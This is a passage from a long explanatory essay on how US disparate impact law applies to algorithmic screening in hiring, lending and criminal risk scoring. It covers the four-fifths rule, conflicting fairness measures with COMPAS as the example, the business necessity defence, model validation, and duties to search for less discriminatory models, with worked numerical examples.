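The appeals court gave an example, which Courthouse News reported, of a force with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. The city could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones and still satisfy the four-fifths rule, because 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, compared with 100% of the white officers. That result depends on an arbitrary choice to compare retention rates rather than dismissal rates, which clearly differ at 18% and zero. A lender faces the same choice between comparing approval rates and refusal rates.

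The city argued that a gap should have to be large as well as statistically significant. According to Maatman and Riley (2014), two lawyers who analysed the decision, the court rejected this argument because no statute, regulation or case offered another numerical measure of "large". The court also pointed out that small gaps reach significance only in large samples, and that an employer can still defend a test by showing it is job-related. The First Circuit confirmed in 2016 that its earlier ruling had settled only the first of the three steps in the case.

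Other courts are less willing to accept statistical significance alone. Chien and colleagues say that courts generally want both statistical and practical significance, and the Sixth Circuit has used the four-fifths rule as a starting point alongside other tests. For this reason, the EEOC suggested that employers ask a software vendor which standard it relied on. The EEOC also noted that a tool can have a disparate impact on people with a combination of characteristics, such as Asian women, which a developer could easily miss. For example, an audit comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would have hidden much of the gap that An and colleagues found between Black women and Black men.

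### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates take no account of who would have done well in the job, and computer scientists have proposed other measures that do. Take a screener that predicts whether a recruit will earn a good rating after a year. For each group, four quantities matter:

- p is the base rate, the share of applicants who would earn a good rating.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of those good applicants whom the model selects.
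- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of the other applicants whom the model selects by mistake.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who would earn a good rating.

One might want all of these except the base rate to be the same for both groups, and the selection rates too. When base rates differ, that is almost always impossible. Of all the applicants in a group, the model correctly selects a fraction p × TPR and mistakenly selects a fraction (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the correct selections divided by all selections:

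PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The ratio of mistaken to correct selections is therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

and rearranging this gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a model has the same positive predictive value (the share of selected applicants who are good) and the same true-positive rate (the share of good applicants it selects) for two groups. Each group's false-positive rate is then proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate, or share of good applicants. If the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model selects nobody by mistake or finds none of the good applicants.

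Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 500 from group A but only 300 from group B would earn a good rating. The model finds 60% of the good applicants in both groups, and 80% of those it selects are good. It selects 375 people from group A, of whom 75 are mistakes, and 225 from group B, of whom 45 are mistakes. The false-positive rates are 75/500, or 15%, and 45/700, or 6.4%. A developer who wanted to equalise something else would have to give up part of this:

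| | TPR | FPR | PPV | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 15% | 80% | 37.5% |
| Group B, with equal TPR and PPV | 60% | 6.4% | 80% | 22.5% |
| Group B, with equal TPR and FPR | 60% | 15% | 63% | 28.5% |
| Group B, with an equal selection rate (one possibility) | 75% | 21% | 60% | 37.5% |

Equal error rates do not satisfy the four-fifths rule here, because the ratio of selection rates is 28.5/37.5, or 0.76, which is below 0.8. An employer usually cannot calculate the error rates from its own records, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It can observe the selection rate and, after a year, the PPV. The base rate may be unreliable, since it depends on ratings that may be biased.

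### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at ProPublica checked its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, against new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who faced no new charge, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28.0% of Black people and 47.7% of white people as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

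Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data supported this: of the defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe relied on predictive value, while ProPublica relied on error rates. The recorded base rates of reoffending also differed, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

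The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the relation derived above in 2017, using COMPAS as the example. Putting the Broward County figures into it gives false-positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, close to those that ProPublica counted. The base rates do not explain the whole gap, because COMPAS also identified 72% of Black reoffenders, compared with 52% of white reoffenders. The base rates were also calculated from new charges, not crimes, so heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could have raised the Black base rate.

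Under disparate impact law, a court would first compare how often each group received the favourable result, rather than use either side's measure. About 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants got a low-risk rating, a ratio of 0.63. Predictive value becomes relevant later, when the party being sued tries to justify the practice. Criminal defendants who challenge a score as racially discriminatory, however, would normally rely on the Constitution, and constitutional claims require proof of intent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The one COMPAS case among the 15 civil actions that Chien and colleagues collected concerned age. Prisoners in New York alleged that the program ignored the maturity they had gained since their offences and so made it harder for younger prisoners to win parole. The case ended in a settlement.

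Error rates matter most directly when the error itself is the harm. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The system once produced more than 900 alerts in five days for a single stored image. The commission brought the case under consumer-protection law and obtained a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of the technology. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified applicant an interview. The harmful error is rejecting a qualified applicant, which false-positive rates don't measure.

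### Whether a model is easier to challenge than a manager

Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that disparate impact doctrine is "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring because the elements of a claim do not map neatly onto such systems. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that algorithms have three properties that human decision-makers lack.

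Consistency means that a model weighs the same criteria in the same way for every applicant, while a manager's judgement of two identical résumés may vary with fatigue, mood or the order in which they arrive. Language models add some randomness, but Kim and Eisler argue that the models' average behaviour across many applicants stays stable and testable. Replicability means that an expert can rerun the model, with or without altered inputs. Kim and Eisler use "flatness" to mean that a model is one fixed process with one set of inputs and weights. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria with unconscious bias, office culture and personal relationships, and no one can separate their effects.

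On this view, the model is the particular practice that the women in *Dukes* could not identify, and a federal court has already called an AI screening system a "unified policy" in *Mobley v. Workday*. The model's reasoning may be impossible to explain, as human judgement often is, but at this stage the plaintiff only has to show what the practice does.

Few applicants deal with only a single, fixed scoring model, but for those who do, Kim and Eisler have the stronger argument. If the developer hands over the screener, an expert can run all 1,000 applicants through it again and show that the software alone produces the 21% and 30% figures.

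Large employers often screen in stages. If a résumé filter, a scoring model and an automated video interview each pass members of group B at 90% of group A's rate, each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but group B's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of group A's. Title VII generally requires a plaintiff to show a disparity at each stage they challenge. A court may treat the whole process as one practice if the plaintiff cannot separate its elements, but three programs that keep separate records will rarely qualify. A significance test could show the disparity at each stage if there are enough applicants, but the plaintiff would need data from all three programs. Balancing the final result is not a defense to a disparity at one stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written test that excluded them disproportionately, even though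 the employer ultimately promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones.

A disparity is even harder to measure when the stages of a decision belong to different companies. The tenants who sued SafeRent complained that its score relied on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants, and did not properly account for housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord a monthly payment. Chien and colleagues use the term "cascading bias" for a disparity that grows as one score feeds into the next, and they found no established method for measuring that growth. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders, so the court did not rule on how much of the disparity each score caused.

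Updates weaken the evidence in another way. If the screener's 1,000 applicants came in over a year and the developer retrained the model every three months, each version screened about 250 people. With the same selection rates, z falls from 3.2 to about 1.6 for each version, and none of the four disparities is statistically significant. A plaintiff could ask the court to treat all four versions as one practice or run each version on the full set of applicants. The second method is the kind of test Kim and Eisler have in mind, but it works only if the developer has kept the old versions. Chien and colleagues describe investigators having to reconstruct them from fragments of code and deployment logs.

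When a recruiter makes the final decision, the model still scores every applicant by the same rule, but the hiring process as a whole may not be uniform. If recruiters follow the score almost every time, the score is still the practice that causes the disparity. If they often overrule it, each for their own reasons, the employer can argue that the case resembles *Dukes*. Records of scores and decisions would show how often recruiters followed the score. The University of Washington experiment, in which people's choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI, supports plaintiffs because it suggests that a recommendation can produce a disparity even when a person makes the final decision.

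Pauline Kim's objection therefore still largely applies to hiring processes that combine several programs and people. Even there, software leaves records that a manager's private judgement does not, and the plaintiff's main difficulty is obtaining them.

### What plaintiffs cannot see

Kim and Eisler acknowledge that the advantages they describe have not led to many successful lawsuits. They attribute this to missing information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm handled their application, let alone which of several algorithms hurt their chances. Those who do know see only their own result, which is not enough to calculate a selection rate.

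Regulators and litigants can demand documents, but Chien and colleagues report that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information because they kept poor records or deliberately withhold information. The data may also omit race. When Allstate settled a case in 2007 over claims that its credit-based pricing charged minority customers too much, it had no record of its policyholders' race, so there was no direct way to identify and notify the people affected. Federal rules restrict the collection of such data in most kinds of lending, so a lender that follows them may be unable to tell whether its model has a disparate impact.

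Investigators then estimate race from other information. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the census figures for a surname and adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group B. The person lives in a neighbourhood that houses 2% of the region's group B but only 0.5% of its group A. The probability that the person belongs to group B is then

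(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 80%

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over how Facebook delivered housing advertisements relies on a privacy-protecting version of this method. Meta agreed to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who see it, and it uses the method's estimates to measure those differences by race.

Mistakes in these estimates can hide a real disparity. Suppose an auditor of the résumé screener estimates each applicant's group and mislabels one in five members of each group. The apparent selection rates become 28.7% for group A and 23.5% for group B. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and z falls to about 1.9, so a model that clearly fails both tests on accurate data narrowly passes them. This calculation assumes the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their group. If they tend to live in particular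 neighbourhoods, and the model also uses location, the error could exaggerate the gap instead.

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms to expose disparities that existing law already covers. One is to let testers sue. Civil rights groups have long sent people to apply for homes they do not want to detect discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) that such testers can sue under the Fair Housing Act. Kim and Eisler would extend this right to testers who submit invented profiles to an algorithm, and they cite a 2020 federal ruling that creating such profiles does not violate the main computer-crime statute. Pairs of profiles that differ only in the name would not reveal a disparity that arises through proxies, so testers would also need realistic profiles like the résumés that Yu and colleagues built.

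They would also require employers, lenders and landlords who use algorithms to report outcomes for each protected group. They model this on the report in which larger employers already state the race and sex of their workforce. That report covers only current employees, but calculating a selection rate also requires the number of applicants. Reporting is fuller in mortgage lending, where federal law requires lenders to disclose data on applications. This allowed borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 to cite a regulator's research on racial disparities based on that public data.

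Kim and Eisler want regulators to have a right to audit algorithms, limited to aggregate results so that companies need not reveal source code or trade secrets. A regulator could calculate the ratio and z from aggregate results, but could not rerun last year's model or find out which of three programs produced the gap. An effective audit right would therefore also have to require companies to keep each version of a model and the results of each stage.

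## Justifying a disparity by business necessity

If the rejected applicants from group B prove that the résumé screener caused their lower selection rate, the employer can still win by showing that the screener is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", a phrase that Title VII uses but does not define.

### From Albemarle to the 1991 Act

Duke Power lost in *Griggs* partly because it had never studied whether its tests predicted performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an employer that had done such a study. Albemarle used two general ability tests to select people for skilled jobs at its paper mill, and before the trial it hired an expert to check them. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the expert compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them in ten groups of jobs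 at the top of the mill's promotion ladders. Only four of the 105 employees in the study were Black.

The U.S. Supreme Court found the employer's study of its two tests inadequate. It held that an employer must show "by professionally acceptable methods" that a test with a disparate impact predicts important parts of the work or correlates significantly with them. The study's results formed an "odd patchwork" that did not support both tests for all the jobs that required them. Nobody could tell what the supervisors had considered when they ranked their staff. High scores among the best senior workers also did not show what beginners needed to do the job.

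A year later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient. It accepted a verbal test for police recruits because scores predicted results in police training courses. The dissenters objected that nobody had linked the test to police work itself.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) lightened the employer's burden. At the Alaskan salmon canneries in the case, most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a practice must serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". A flimsy justification was not enough, but the practice did not have to be essential. The employer only had to produce evidence of a justification. The workers then had to persuade the court that it was inadequate, so they lost if the evidence was evenly balanced.

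Congress reversed that last rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer must now persuade the court that its practice is justified, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The plaintiff still has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The Act did not settle how strong the justification must be. Its statement of purposes, reprinted by Open Casebook, refers to the concepts in *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but the Court had admitted in *Wards Cove* that those decisions phrased the test in different ways. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the Third Circuit read the Act strictly. A transit police force required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which almost 60% of men and 12% of women could do. The court held that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, a standard the force later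 met. By contrast, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, requires only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose.

The difference matters for a screener that ranks applicants. An employer that advances the top quarter because it has time to interview only that many has not identified the minimum the job requires. It would struggle to defend that cutoff under the Third Circuit's standard but would win easily under the Justice Department's.

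### Three ways to validate a model

The *Uniform Guidelines* of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, recognise three kinds of evidence that a selection test is valid. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines for review. Courts could still apply *Albemarle*, although the Supreme Court took its wording in that case from earlier guidelines.

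Criterion validity requires data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. If the developer trained the model to predict whom the employer used to hire, its accuracy shows only how well it matches past hiring decisions, which are not work behaviour. A model trained on managers' ratings of employees comes closer to meeting the requirement, but it has the same weakness as Albemarle's study unless the employer can show what the managers were rating. The employer also has no ratings for the people it turned away.

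In a large dataset, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. With records on 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 between score and rating just reaches the usual standard of significance, though it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in ratings. Gail Heriot, a law professor whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, reads the *Guidelines* as requiring both statistical significance and a correlation strong enough to justify the disparate impact.

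Content validity requires the test to be a representative sample of the job. A coding exercise for a programmer might qualify, and so might a model that marks the exercise, if it gives credit for what matters on the job. A résumé is not a sample of work, and training a model on past hires or ratings cannot change that, because content validity depends on what the applicant is asked to do in the test.

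Construct validity requires evidence that a test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. A developer who claims that its software measures conscientiousness from a video interview would have to show that the scores reflect conscientiousness rather than, for instance, accent or lighting. The employer would also need evidence that conscientiousness matters in this job. A developer who trains a model directly on hires or ratings does not specify any such characteristic, so the model cannot be validated this way.

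Most résumé screeners therefore depend on criterion validity, and a study done for one job may not cover another. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, a set of teaching notes, points out that the *Guidelines* allow one validity study to be used for several jobs only if the jobs involve substantially the same main tasks. A developer that tested its model on call-centre staff cannot simply pass the results to a hospital hiring receptionists. The hospital would have to defend the model in court, but the developer would hold most of the data needed for the defence.

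### Does accurate prediction justify the disparity?

An employer with a good criterion study could defend its screener like this:

1. The screener accurately predicts which recruits will earn good ratings.
2. A screener that accurately predicts good ratings is job-related and serves a business need.
3. The disparity it causes is therefore justified.

Barocas and Selbst concluded in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that the law on business necessity tends to favour the employer. Courts and the *Guidelines* accept predictive power as a justification, and machine learning searches for whatever predicts the target. In their view, an applicant who cannot show that the correlations are spurious will probably lose, even if the correlations result from past prejudice.

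The defence is weakest if the ratings are biased. Suppose an employer hires 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group do good work. Supervisors give good ratings to all 50 good workers in group A but to only 35 of the 50 in group B. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly looks 100% accurate, and it approves 50 people from group A and 35 from group B, a ratio of 0.70. A fairer model that identified all 100 good workers would differ from the ratings in 15 cases and look only 92.5% accurate. A developer who compared the models' accuracy on the employer's records would choose the biased one. The first step of the employer's argument would be true and the second false, as with the health-care program that predicted costs well but measured illness poorly.

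*Albemarle* supports this objection because the Court refused to take supervisors' rankings on trust, but *Washington v. Davis* favors employers because the Court accepted a substitute for job performance. Applicants would have a stronger case if they could compare the ratings with something more objective, such as sales or error rates. The objection is weaker in lending, where models are usually trained to predict whether the borrower will repay.

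Even if the ratings are fair, the model may rely on a correlation nobody can explain. It might favour applicants who used a particular web browser, because people who used that browser earned better ratings in the past. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Pauline Kim objected that the job-relatedness test becomes circular if a correlation is enough to pass it, because developers build models by searching for correlations. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) describes the legal question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

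These objections support a reply to Barocas and Selbst. Since 1991 employers have had to prove business necessity, and an employer that cannot explain its model may be unable to do so. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich developed this reply in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), a fictional court opinion that requires the employer to show that its model's scores explain job performance and do not merely correlate with it.

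The reply sets a stricter standard than the *Guidelines*, whose definition of criterion validity does not require an explanation. An employer with a strong correlation, confirmed on new recruits and measured against fair ratings, would probably win even if it could not say why browser choice mattered. But few employers have evidence that good. Without an explanation, an employer will also struggle to rule out that browser choice is a proxy for race or for the supervisors' prejudices. An employer that offers only the vendor's assurance that the model works should lose, because it has proved nothing about the job in question.

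A single accuracy figure can also hide errors about one group. In a study like Albemarle's, a model might correctly classify 81 of the 101 employees who were not Black but only two of the four Black employees. Its overall accuracy would be 79%, almost the same as its 80% accuracy for the larger group, although it did no better than chance for the smaller one. Four people are too few to prove that the model fails for Black staff, or for the employer to prove that it works for them.

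A screener's accuracy can also decline after the validation study ends. The screener may have learned to reward polished writing when writing a good résumé took skill. Once most applicants use a language model to write theirs, employers will learn much less about them from polish. The statute requires the employer to show that the practice "is" job-related, so an old study is weak evidence if the applicants or the job have changed. Regular retraining might restore accuracy, but the employer would then have to defend a version of the model that the original study did not test.

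Even if an employer answers every objection and proves business necessity, the court must still decide, in the third step, whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

### Which parts of a disparity pass through qualifications?

Suppose a model scores men higher than women partly because the men have more experience and partly because it responds to their names. The employer could try to justify the disparity due to experience, but it has no obvious defence for the disparity due to names. Yu and colleagues designed *PopResume* to separate the two. They treat years of experience and level of education as job-relevant qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. They call the rest of the disparity the direct effect.

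An invented example shows how the parts add up. A model gives men's and women's résumés the same average score of 70. Men gain 3 points over women from their qualifications but lose 1 through their names and home states and 2 through the direct effect:

total difference = qualifications + proxies + direct effect = 3 − 1 − 2 = 0

A comparison of average scores would reveal no problem, even though the model's scores depend on sex in ways unrelated to qualifications. To measure the effect of qualifications, the method estimates how the average score would change if one group had the other's education and experience but kept its own names and home states. The estimate can depend on whether the qualifications or the proxies change first, so Yu and colleagues average the results from both orders.

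They tested four models that read text and four that read images of résumés, some of them with a photograph. Each model received a job description and scored applicants' suitability from 0 to 100. Across the five occupations, three résumé formats and two characteristics, this gave 120 tests:

| Pattern | Tests |
|---|---|
| Qualifications were the only route with a significant effect | 6 of 120 |
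| Proxies were the only route with a significant effect | 6 of 120 |
| Both qualifications and proxies had significant effects | 53 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancelled out | 6 of 120 |

The list of patterns is incomplete, and some tests may fit more than one. Still, only six tests showed the pattern an employer would most like to present in court. Photographs added a further risk because attaching one noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

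Yu and colleagues' results depend on which attributes they call job-relevant. They include education for all five occupations, although *Griggs* itself struck down a diploma requirement. Counting years of experience may also penalise women who took time off to raise children. Conversely, an applicant's home state could be relevant if the job requires a state licence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one possible classification, and that whether a route is fair depends on law, society and context.

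In a lawsuit, the employer would have to prove that each qualification was job-related, and a judge or jury would decide. In a private audit, the developer or employer that commissions the work may decide for itself, and it has an incentive to count too many qualifications as job-related. A court should therefore treat such an audit as evidence of where a disparity comes from, not as proof that any part of it is justified. The study by Yu and colleagues has no data on job performance, so it cannot show that the qualifications predict it. They also have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model.

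### When better prediction widens the gap

A fair target and a well-validated model would not necessarily reduce the disparity. Banks and colleagues argue that AI upsets the old assumption that more accurate decisions are also more equal. In the civil rights era, barriers to opportunity often caused both mistakes and disparities. White staff at Duke Power had done the work well without diplomas, so abolishing the diploma requirement could have made hiring both more accurate and more equal. But if groups live in unequal circumstances that affect the outcome a model predicts, a more accurate model may reproduce more of that inequality.

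Take 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 500 from group A and 300 from group B would do well in the job. The employer interviews 800 people in total. It could draw lots, use a model that selects 70% of the good applicants and 20% of the others in each group, or use a perfect model:

| Method | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio of selection rates | Share of those selected who would do well |
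|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Moderately accurate model | 450 | 350 | 0.78 | 70% |
| Perfect model | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 100% |

Each improvement in accuracy strengthens the employer's case for business necessity and increases the disparity. The moderately accurate model already falls below the four-fifths threshold.

The gap widens here because the example assumes that fewer people in group B would do well. That might be true if they had attended worse schools, but it might only appear true because supervisors underrated them. If the groups were equally able and the employer had been judging them by coarse features, better information could improve accuracy and narrow the gap. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the tension does not always arise, citing a 2021 study of public policy applications in which the trade-off between fairness and effectiveness was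 negligible.

Banks and colleagues point out that when reducing a disparity would make a model less accurate, disparate impact law provides little guidance on how much accuracy an employer should give up, or on which of the conflicting fairness measures should come first. An applicant who accepts that the employer's model is accurate can still look for another that predicts almost as well but selects more people from group B, since models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their disparate impact.

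## Whether a less discriminatory model was available

Even a justified practice is unlawful under Title VII if the applicant demonstrates an "alternative employment practice" with less disparate impact and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. For a résumé screener, the obvious alternative is another version of the same software.

### What the applicant must show

Congress did not define "alternative employment practice". The Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires courts to apply the concept as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the law was unsettled on that date. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court had said only that applicants could point to other selection devices that would also serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*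 (1988), four justices wanted the alternative to be "equally as effective", taking its cost into account. A majority adopted that standard in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then set the decision aside.

Lower courts have disagreed ever since about whether the alternative must be equally effective or only comparably effective. The housing department rejected the stricter standard in 2013, tried to impose it in 2020 and dropped it again in 2023. Black and colleagues think the looser standard is the better reading of Title VII, because Congress repudiated the decision that had adopted the stricter one. Under either standard, courts want evidence that the alternative would reduce the disparity, and they reject speculative proposals.

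The word "refuses" is also hard to apply, since an employer cannot easily refuse a model it has never heard of. Three employment lawyers, Scherer, King and Mrkonich, argued in 2019 that an employer should be liable for past harm only if it had considered the alternative and rejected it. Under their rule, a court could only order an employer that did not know of a better model to use it in the future, so the rule would reward developers for not looking for one.

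### Why many models can do the same job

Model multiplicity means that many models can predict about equally well but differ in other ways, including the disparities they produce between groups. If the best achievable model misclassifies one person out of ten, then ten different models could each be 90% accurate and each be wrong about a different person. In a larger population, the mistakes can fall in far more ways, some of which give two groups more similar selection rates.

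With unlimited data there would be a single best model, but developers have limited data and make many arbitrary choices. Even the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, can change which borderline applicants a model selects.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* by training thousands of models on each of three public datasets, one of them covering mortgage applications in New York in 2017. They used three standard methods and compared white people's selection rate with everyone else's. The gap in disparity between the most and least discriminatory models was often about 20%, whereas accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was in the mortgage data, where choosing the least discriminatory model of one type could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

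The models probably varied more than commercial ones would, because each learned from a sample of at most 3,000 records and lenders often have hundreds of thousands. The mortgage models also predicted whether the lender had granted the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so their "accuracy" meant agreement with lenders' past decisions.

### How a search works

A developer searches for a less discriminatory model by changing one or more choices, retraining the model and measuring accuracy and disparity on records left out of training. Black and colleagues list choices at every stage of development. A lender could define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment. A developer could also drop some features, collect others, fill in missing values differently, try another type of model or change the random seed. Moving the cut-off changes selection rates without retraining.

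The developer needs data on race or sex, or estimates of them, to measure the disparity, but does not have to use those data in training. (Whether it may lawfully choose a model for its racial results is a separate dispute.)

Suppose the developer of the résumé screener tries four new versions, and that it somehow knows how well all 1,000 applicants would have done in the job:

| Version | Accuracy | Advanced from group A | Advanced from group B | Ratio of selection rates |
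|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 |
| New random seed | 81% | 180 of 600 | 90 of 400 | 0.75 |
| Without career gaps | 80% | 180 of 600 | 102 of 400 | 0.85 |
| Without university names | 78% | 180 of 600 | 96 of 400 | 0.80 |
| Without either feature | 76% | 180 of 600 | 114 of 400 | 0.95 |

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model improves its accuracy or its ratio without worsening the other. The frontier here includes the version with a new seed, the version without career gaps, and the version without career gaps or university names. The original is not on the frontier, because the new seed gives the same accuracy with less disparity. The version that removes only university names is not on it either, because removing only career gaps does better on both measures. This frontier covers only the models tried so far, and a longer search might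 find better ones.

The employer has no accuracy-based reason to keep the original model over the version trained with a new seed. But the new-seed version still falls below the four-fifths threshold, so applicants would ask for the version that leaves out career gaps. That version clears the threshold, and its gap in selection rates is no longer statistically significant (z is about 1.5), but it makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

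### Is 80% accuracy "equally effective"?

An accuracy figure alone does not show what those ten mistakes would cost the employer. If the new version advances everyone the original did and adds 18 people from group B, the employer would interview four more people who would do well in the job and 14 more who would not. Whether that is a worse result depends on what an interview costs and how hard good recruits are to find.

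The one-point difference might also be due to chance. In a test on 1,000 people, the margin of error for an accuracy of 80% is about 2.5 points either way. Comparing the two versions on the same people is more precise. If they disagree only on those 18 people, and the original is right on 14 of them and the new version on four, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if they disagree on 150 people and the original is right on 80 of them, chance could easily explain the difference.

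A dispute over this question ended one search for a less discriminatory model. Upstart, an American company whose models help lenders assess and price consumer loans, agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor then trained models on different subsets of the original features and adjusted the training settings.

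To decide which models performed comparably, the monitor estimated the uncertainty in Upstart's measure of performance. It reasoned that if Upstart accepted this much uncertainty about its existing model, another model within the same range would probably serve the business equally well. One alternative significantly reduced the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within a 10-point range on Upstart's scale. Another reduced them further but stayed only within a 20-point range.

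Upstart rejected the monitor's method, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and the two sides never agreed on a test. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had already replaced the model by the time the monitor reported its results. Koepke and Hsu, who wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* with three others, had advised a civil rights group that took part, so the paper's account of the search as a success comes from one side of the dispute. The lower disparities were nonetheless measured on a commercial lending model.

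In their argument, Black and colleagues count two models as equivalent only if the organisation using them would treat them as interchangeable. This definition is deliberately strict, and they do not propose it as the legal standard. They accept that the law may sometimes require a somewhat less accurate alternative.

A court deciding how much accuracy loss is acceptable needs better evidence than the margin each side prefers, and the developer's own conduct is good evidence. If the developer has released updates that lost a point of accuracy, or has chosen a slightly worse model because it was cheaper to run, it can hardly call a one-point loss unacceptable when the benefit goes to group B. On that evidence, the version without career gaps should count as comparably effective, though it would fail a test that required strict equality.

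### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues want the search to happen before anyone sues. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an imperfect model has a disparate impact, another model almost always exists that predicts as well with less disparity.
2. A developer that compares models only on accuracy is unlikely to find it.
3. The developer can search for it far more cheaply than an applicant can.
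4. A model is not "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally effective one with less disparity.

"Less Discriminatory Algorithms", by Emily Black and others, concludes that a defendant who relies on business necessity should have to show that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using the one it chose. The paper also calls for regulators to require such searches directly.

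Multiplicity supports the claim that a less discriminatory model exists, but it does not guarantee a large improvement. Fewer models are acceptable when a developer has to protect more groups, because a model that narrows the gap between Black and white applicants may widen the one between Hispanic and white applicants, or between men and women. For this reason, the Upstart monitor would not recommend a model that created a new disparity for another protected group.

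If hundreds of models are about equally accurate, a developer who chooses by accuracy alone is unlikely to pick the least discriminatory one. Even a deliberate search can stop too early. Black and colleagues cite a vendor, FairPlay, that found no suitable alternative for lenders in 100 searches but found some in 300.

Critics of the proposal mostly object to the cost. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting the computing power for their roughly four million small models would have cost about $165. Large models and datasets cost much more, and the developer also has to collect data on protected characteristics and pay people to check the results. Black and colleagues would scale the duty to the cost of each step, the severity of the disparity and the methods that research has shown to work. They would not let a firm count money it had already spent on a model it never tested for disparate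 impact.

The legal claim about necessity is the most contestable. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a practice is necessary only if there is no acceptable alternative, and some later courts have agreed. The *Uniform Guidelines* also tell employers to investigate alternatives when they validate a test. But the 1991 Act expressly requires the applicant to demonstrate the alternative, and when Black and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on a duty to search for better algorithms. If employers had to disprove alternatives to establish business necessity, the applicant's separate burden would seem redundant. Black and colleagues answer that the employer would have to show only a reasonable search, so the applicant could still prove that the search missed an alternative.

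The proposal also fits some defendants better than others. A bank that builds its own lending model can search for less discriminatory alternatives during development, but an employer that bought a résumé screener usually cannot retrain it. To defend itself, the employer would need the developer's records of that search and would be wise to ask for them before signing the contract.

### Overfitting, and when to stop

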